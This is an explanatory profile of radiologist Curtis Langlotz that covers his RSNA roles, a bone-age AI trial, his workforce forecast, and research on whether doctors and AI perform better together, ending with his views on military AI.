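| Average difference from the experts | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Differences of more than 12 months | 13% | 9.3% |
| Differences of more than 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average improvement was about 18 days of skeletal age. David Rubin, a radiologist at New York University, wrote in an accompanying editorial that this was unlikely to matter clinically. He also doubted that saving 40 seconds a few times a day would justify the purchase for a practice that does few of these exams. The drop in very large errors is more interesting, since a two-year error could mislead a doctor, but it was a drop from only about 13 X-rays without AI to 4 with it.

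The AI's effect also differed between hospitals. At one, radiologists were less accurate when they had the AI. They were better at the task overall than radiologists elsewhere, but more likely to change an accurate AI estimate for the worse. A hospital therefore can't assume it will get the average benefit, and an algorithm's accuracy alone doesn't show how a particular group of doctors will do with it.

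### RSNA offices and programs

Langlotz joined the RSNA's board in 2016 as liaison for information technology and the annual meeting. He became chair in November 2022 and president on November 26, 2023, according to RSNA (2023). His term ended on December 1, 2024, when RSNA (2024) announced Umar Mahmood of Massachusetts General Hospital as the new president. Langlotz's Stanford profile wrongly dates the term to 2024–25.

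The RSNA credits Langlotz with leading the development of several of its informatics projects, including RadLex and the Imaging AI Certificate, a program that teaches radiologists how AI works and how to evaluate and use it in practice.

The RSNA's AI challenges are more clearly a group effort. For each one, the society gathers images from many hospitals and recruits specialists to label them. Teams train algorithms on most of the images, and the organizers score the entries on images whose labels they kept secret. The 2024 challenge, on wear and narrowing in the lower spine, drew more than 1,800 teams. It took place during Langlotz's presidency, but the RSNA's announcements don't list the challenges among the projects he led.

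He has a more direct role in the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), as one of its principal investigators. MIDRC is a repository of images for research, and it began with COVID-19. The NIH funds it, and the RSNA runs it with other professional societies. By November 2023 it had taken in more than 300,000 imaging exams. MIDRC also helped pay for Merlin.

### The 2024 President's Address

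Langlotz gave his President's Address, "Building Intelligent Connections", in Chicago on the last day of his term. He centered it on a patient called Lane, a 55-year-old former smoker with chronic kidney failure who fell off her bike in 2015. Radiology Business' *RSNA president offers 6 ingredients for a ‘better AI future’* has the fullest account of the address.

Lane's chest CT needed a contrast injection, which injured her kidneys and kept her in the hospital overnight. The radiologist missed two broken ribs but found a lung nodule that needed a follow-up scan. Six months later, the clinic near her home did not have the earlier images and recommended a biopsy. Lane had to go back to the hospital, pay $10 for a CD and deliver it herself. The old images showed that the nodule had not grown, and the clinic canceled the biopsy.

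Langlotz then retold the story with better technology. An AI summary warns the doctors about her kidneys, so they give her fluids to protect them. Other models find the fractures and the nodule with no false alarms, and a chatbot explains the report to her in plain language. The clinic's PACS fetches the old scan automatically.

This best case assumes that every program works. Some evidence supports the chatbot, at least for rewriting reports. In a 2026 review, Alabed, Langlotz and colleagues pooled 38 studies of radiology reports simplified by AI. Patients rated the simplified versions about 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 2 for the originals. About 7 percent of the simplified versions contained an error, and just under 1 percent contained a clinically significant one, though the figure for significant errors comes from only two studies.

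The canceled biopsy had little to do with AI. Lane needed her images sent from one computer to another, so Langlotz's first proposal was to "ditch the disk" and exchange all images over the internet.

He also wanted patients to be able to donate their data for research as easily as they sign up for organ donation. That would give them a more active role than they usually have. For Merlin, an ethics board let the researchers use old scans and records without asking each patient for consent, which is common in research of this kind.

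His third proposal was more research on how people and machines work together, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. In the bone-age trial, good radiologists at one hospital had done nearly the opposite and overridden good advice. Langlotz said that models should normally explain their reasoning and "express their confidence (or the lack of it)", as Antonopoulos reported in the meeting's daily bulletin.

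The rest of the list concerned oversight. Langlotz argued that US regulation puts too much weight on clearing a product for sale and too little on what happens afterward, and compared the rules to the chassis of a 1976 Oldsmobile. He asked developers to publish "model cards", similar to nutrition labels, that describe how they trained each model. Before using a model on children, for example, a hospital could check whether it had been trained only on data from adults. He also wanted an independent reviewer, like *Consumer Reports*, to compare competing products.

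Finally, he called for clinical trials of high-stakes algorithms and for continued checks after hospitals install them, because a new scanner or a new strain of pneumonia can make a model less accurate. Those checks take staff and money at every site. Even Stanford, which has its own AI center, planned to test only three to five models in the first year of its hospital program.

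## What does he say about AI replacing radiologists, and about when to trust it?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character, who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

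Langlotz replied in 2017 that AI would not replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". He told Book (2024) that he had tweeted the line. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, he also used it at the RSNA's meeting that November, where he asked how many people would like to fly in a plane with no human pilot. He said that pilots are happy to leave the monotonous parts of a flight to the autopilot, and that passengers are happy to have someone who can take over.

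The slogan is about which radiologists will keep their jobs and leaves open how many will. One radiologist who uses AI could replace one colleague who doesn't, or three. Langlotz didn't give numbers on this until 2025.

### The 2019 editorial

Langlotz (2019) gave his reasons at more length in an editorial, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* His best reason is that AI was good at recognizing horses, meaning common diseases, but "a long way from recognizing zebras", meaning rare ones. Algorithms of the time could match specialists on one disease or a handful, but a full catalog of radiology has nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations.

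He also argued from history. When MRI arrived, some people thought the images were so clear that other doctors could read them unaided, but someone had to understand the machine well enough to tell a real abnormality from an artifact, and radiologists learned to do it. He also cited bank tellers, whose numbers in the United States grew as cash machines spread. There were 485,000 tellers and 60,000 machines in 1985, and 527,000 tellers and 352,000 machines in 2002. His figure of 638,000 tellers for 2018 was a projection.

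The editorial ends by dismissing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Langlotz called the idea of such a machine replacing radiologists "just as fanciful today as attaching human qualities to submarines". That was his view in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and he does not appear to have returned to the subject in public. *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025) includes a colleague's prediction that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2026, but Langlotz's own forecast there was only about medicine.

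He did revise the argument about zebras in his contribution. He expected the models behind his predicted "ChatGPT moment" to help diagnose rare diseases for which there are few examples. If they succeed, his best reason from 2019 gets weaker. He still repeated the slogan to Knowable Magazine in 2026.

Hinton has partly changed his mind too. He now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and got the timing wrong, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He was more accurate about what AI could do. Knowable Magazine notes that some tools now read certain images as well as trained radiologists or better, while the number of radiologists keeps growing.

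### The workforce forecast

In December 2025 Langlotz published *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which forecasts how many hours of radiologists' work AI could save in the United States within five years. He used task-based analysis, which splits a job into tasks and estimates the effect of AI on each.

He took the tasks from two studies in which observers timed radiologists at work. One followed 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals, and the other followed a single trainee specialist at an academic hospital. On average across the two, performing and interpreting imaging studies took 66.7 percent of the time, choosing how to run each scan took 5.5 percent, and conversations with colleagues and patients took about 11 percent. He then divided the interpretation time among X-rays, CT, mammography and other kinds of imaging.

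Next he assumed a low and a high effect for each use of AI on each task, based on published evidence where it existed and his own judgment otherwise. Finally he multiplied the effects together. For instance, if better ordering software prevents 3 percent of scans, report drafting can save time only on the other 97 percent.

The table applies his middle estimates to reading time for three kinds of imaging. A factor of 0.80 means the work takes 80 percent as long as before. The totals in the last row follow from his paper's assumptions but do not appear in the paper.

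| Use of AI | X-rays | CT | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing unneeded orders | – | 0.97 | – |
| Summarizing the patient's history | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Study delegation | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Detecting abnormalities | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Triage (putting urgent studies first) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Suggesting diagnoses | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Looking for extra findings | 1.02 | 1.02 | – |
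| Report drafting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Reading time left** | **0.45** | **0.74** | **0.38** |

For X-rays, the factors multiply to 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.02 × 0.80 ≈ 0.45, so reading them would take about 55 percent less time. Without study delegation, which lets AI clear some studies as normal with no human reading, the saving would be only about 26 percent. The 1.02 is for AI that looks for extra findings, such as calcium in the heart's arteries, which adds work because a radiologist has to check and report them.

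Across all tasks, Langlotz projected a 33 percent cut in hours, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the cut would come from report drafting and study delegation, and very little from the detection and triage tools that hospitals can already buy.

The delegation figures look high. The studies he cites found that AI could clear up to 50 percent of screening mammograms and up to 40 percent of outpatient X-rays. He used those maximums as his middle estimates and applied them to all mammograms and all X-rays, including X-rays of hospital inpatients, which are more likely to show something wrong. Normal exams are also probably the quickest to read, so removing 40 percent of exams would remove less than 40 percent of the work.

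A randomized trial gives some support for large savings in mammography. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and AI cut the reading workload by 44.3 percent, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. But the trial took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and AI mainly decided which mammograms needed only one reader. Langlotz warns that countries with double reading will see different effects.

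### Will more scans make up the difference?

Langlotz concludes that radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs, because growth in imaging will probably "more than offset" the hours AI saves. He notes that the number of CT, MRI and similar studies nearly doubled in the past decade while the number of radiologists hardly changed.

He did not model that growth, but its effect can be roughly calculated. On his middle estimate, the same work would take 67 percent of the hours, so the amount of work would have to grow by 49 percent (1 / 0.67 ≈ 1.49) to keep radiologists as busy as before. Work that doubles in ten years grows by about 41 percent in five (√2 ≈ 1.41). Total hours would then fall by about 5 percent (0.67 × 1.41 ≈ 0.95). At that rate, growth would offset the savings if AI saved less than about 29 percent of the hours. At the top of his range, where AI saves 49 percent of the hours,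 the work would have to nearly double in five years.

The doubling also covers only cross-sectional scans such as CT and MRI. He gives no growth rate for X-rays and mammograms, where he expects AI to save the largest share of reading time.

Still, I think his conclusion about jobs is reasonable for the next five years. He says the projected effects are probably at the upper end of a range, since hospitals will adopt the tools in phases, few will adopt all of them, and many people may resist letting AI clear studies on its own. Most areas are also short of radiologists, so a 5 percent drop in hours would shrink the backlog before anyone lost a job. These are better reasons than growth in volume, which he admits "may not continue".

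### Can tasks be separated?

Angela Aristidou, who studies organizations at University College London, objects to this kind of forecast in general. In *Reconfiguring work* (2026), she argues that task-based models wrongly treat a job as a set of separable parts, though she doesn't discuss Langlotz's paper. When AI takes over one task, even a narrow one such as outlining the organs that radiation treatment should avoid, it can change who is responsible for what and create new work elsewhere. Time saved on the task may not save the department time overall. Routine work also gives trainees the judgment they will later need to supervise AI.

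Langlotz's method is open to this objection because he multiplies the effects as if they were independent. He also left out the time radiologists will spend monitoring AI, although he has called for such monitoring. But Aristidou's alternative includes no estimate of hours, which a department needs when deciding how many people to train.

A large field study shows how hard it is to measure AI's savings in a real hospital. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Time per diagnosis stayed about the same, which fits Langlotz's assumption that detection tools save little time. Yet the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, while the total rose only 16 percent. This suggests that fewer radiologists were reading the scans,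 a change in how the work was organized that a table of tasks would miss. Patients' death rates did not change.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In the same study, radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots that AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 percent. The drop alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the program was usually right or had stopped checking so carefully.

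Langlotz draws a similar distinction. In an undated interview for the Precision World Medicine Conference, Langlotz said that AI can be "persuasive but wrong", so he separates trust, which people sometimes misplace, from trustworthiness, which a system has to earn. He named four ways to earn it:

- randomized trials showing that patients do better when doctors use the system
- governance that checks whether it works in each new setting
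- accurate explanations of its conclusions
- well-calibrated confidence

A program's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. For example, of the scans to which it gives an 80 percent chance of showing a tumor, about 80 percent should show one.

Explanations are the least reliable item on the list, because they can be persuasive even when wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the other two forms showed no clear gain.

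That result may not be due to the explanations, because GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the team looked only at cases where GPT-4's answers were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time, much the same as those who saw no real explanation. Those who saw the ranked list followed the wrong top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

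Langlotz told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that radiologists must carefully examine every false alert from a detection program, and that language models are prone to factual errors. In July 2026 he told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage programs can slow radiologists down by giving false alerts they must examine.

He also told Orenstein that AI might do best with no human oversight on screening studies that are almost certainly normal. The two positions fit together once you work through the numbers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people screened have cancer, and that a program catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy people. It will raise 99 false alarms and only 9 real ones, so a person needs to check them. Among the 892 people it clears, just one has cancer. The same program is unreliable when it says yes and very reliable when it says no.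 (These figures are invented, and whether one missed cancer is acceptable depends on how many a radiologist would miss.)

Langlotz applied his concern with trustworthiness to data and regulation in two policy briefs. In 2020 he, Amit Kaushal and Russ Altman pointed out that the images used to train medical AI were not geographically representative of the country, and called for nationwide data sharing. In 2021 he, David Larson and Daniel Rubin asked for stronger regulatory guidance on testing and performance standards for diagnostic software. Stanford HAI's *Curtis Langlotz* lists both briefs.

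### Are doctors and AI better together?

The slogan depends on Langlotz's claim that a "human plus a machine is better than either one alone", which he said had been true since he began studying AI in the 1980s. Stanford's Department of Biomedical Data Science quotes the comment in *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*.

In a hypothetical example he gave Knowable Magazine, AI detects 95 percent of the lung nodules on a chest CT and radiologists detect 90 percent, but the radiologists find some that the AI missed. If the AI's misses were unrelated to the radiologists', the two together would find 99.5 percent, but only if the radiologist accepted every correct AI detection. The pair may also combine their false alarms.

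Langlotz wrote in his 2019 editorial that people and machines together had outperformed either alone since the first diagnostic programs. But he had described a counterexample a few paragraphs earlier. US radiologists rushed to buy software that marked possible cancers on mammograms, partly because the government had arranged extra payment for using it. Later research found that the software had no appreciable effect on radiologists' accuracy.

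More recent studies have often found that AI does better without the doctor:

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians, written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians, written cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Ruffle and colleagues, 11 radiologists, brain MRI | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.824 |

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the Goh trial, which randomly assigned physicians to work with or without a language model. Access to the model made no significant difference to their scores, although the model did far better by itself. The physicians came from general and emergency medicine, and none of the work involved interpreting images.

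In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI outperformed 78 percent of them, but having its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. They gave its advice too little weight, as some radiologists had in the bone-age trial. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data and found a small gain, from 90.09 to 90.61 percent. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate to begin with, or if their confidence better matched their accuracy. Langlotz coauthored the 2025 paper that described the dataset.

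Doctors can also give AI too much weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong answers. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, which found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

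Langlotz accepts these results. He told the conference interviewer that they are often due to "suboptimal collaboration" between doctors and AI, and told Orenstein that they show clinicians need training.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing that reply. Eric Horvitz, a co-author, had returned to decision theory at Stanford in the same years as Langlotz. The team noted that the physicians in the Goh trial may have been unskilled at prompting the model, so they designed the collaboration in advance. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI described where they agreed and disagreed and criticized both views. Physicians' scores rose from 75 percent to 82 percent when they gave their opinion first, and to 85 percent when the AI went first.

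Better collaboration helped a lot, as Langlotz would expect. But the AI alone still scored highest, at 90 percent in the paper's abstract and 87 percent in its results section. The difference between the AI and the physicians using it was not statistically significant, so the result was closer to a tie than a win for collaboration.

In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) found a combination that scored higher than AI alone. Radiologists and an AI model predicted from MRI scans taken without contrast dye whether a tumor would show up if the dye were used. The radiologists improved when they saw the model's answer, but the best score, 0.841, came when the model made the final prediction after receiving the radiologist's answer and confidence level. That was only slightly above the 0.824 the model scored alone, and the margins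 of error overlap. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a method that combined the opinions of radiologists and AI also outperformed AI alone.

These results support Langlotz's view that people and machines make different mistakes. They do not show that a doctor who consults AI and then decides will usually beat the AI, which is how most people would understand his claim. Blaming poor collaboration is a weak general defense because it could explain away any trial in which AI alone does better. That explanation becomes a testable prediction only if someone specifies the better way of working beforehand and compares it with AI alone, as Everett's team did.

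Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who cofounded a radiology AI company, told Orenstein that the work should instead be divided, with AI handling some kinds of cases independently and radiologists taking others. Langlotz's support for AI-only reading of normal screening studies is a step in that direction. Langlotz also told Knowable Magazine that "we are just at the very beginning of understanding" how to get the best from people and machines together, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that has held since the 1980s.

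### AI in war

Langlotz has applied some of this thinking outside medicine. In March 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues (2026) wrote separate short commentaries for *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?*

Langlotz argued that the United States needs military AI to stay ahead of its adversaries, and that private companies should not determine military strategy. He also said that the government should not threaten a company's existence just because it disagrees with the company's values. He worried that a ban on "mass surveillance" might still let the government analyze similar personal data bought from commercial sources.

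His experience in medicine taught him that the meaning of "human in the loop" isn't always clear. In 2017 he used the example of an autopilot to reassure radiologists that a person would stay in charge. He later asked whether a fighter pilot is meaningfully in the loop after switching on an autopilot that makes split-second targeting decisions by itself.
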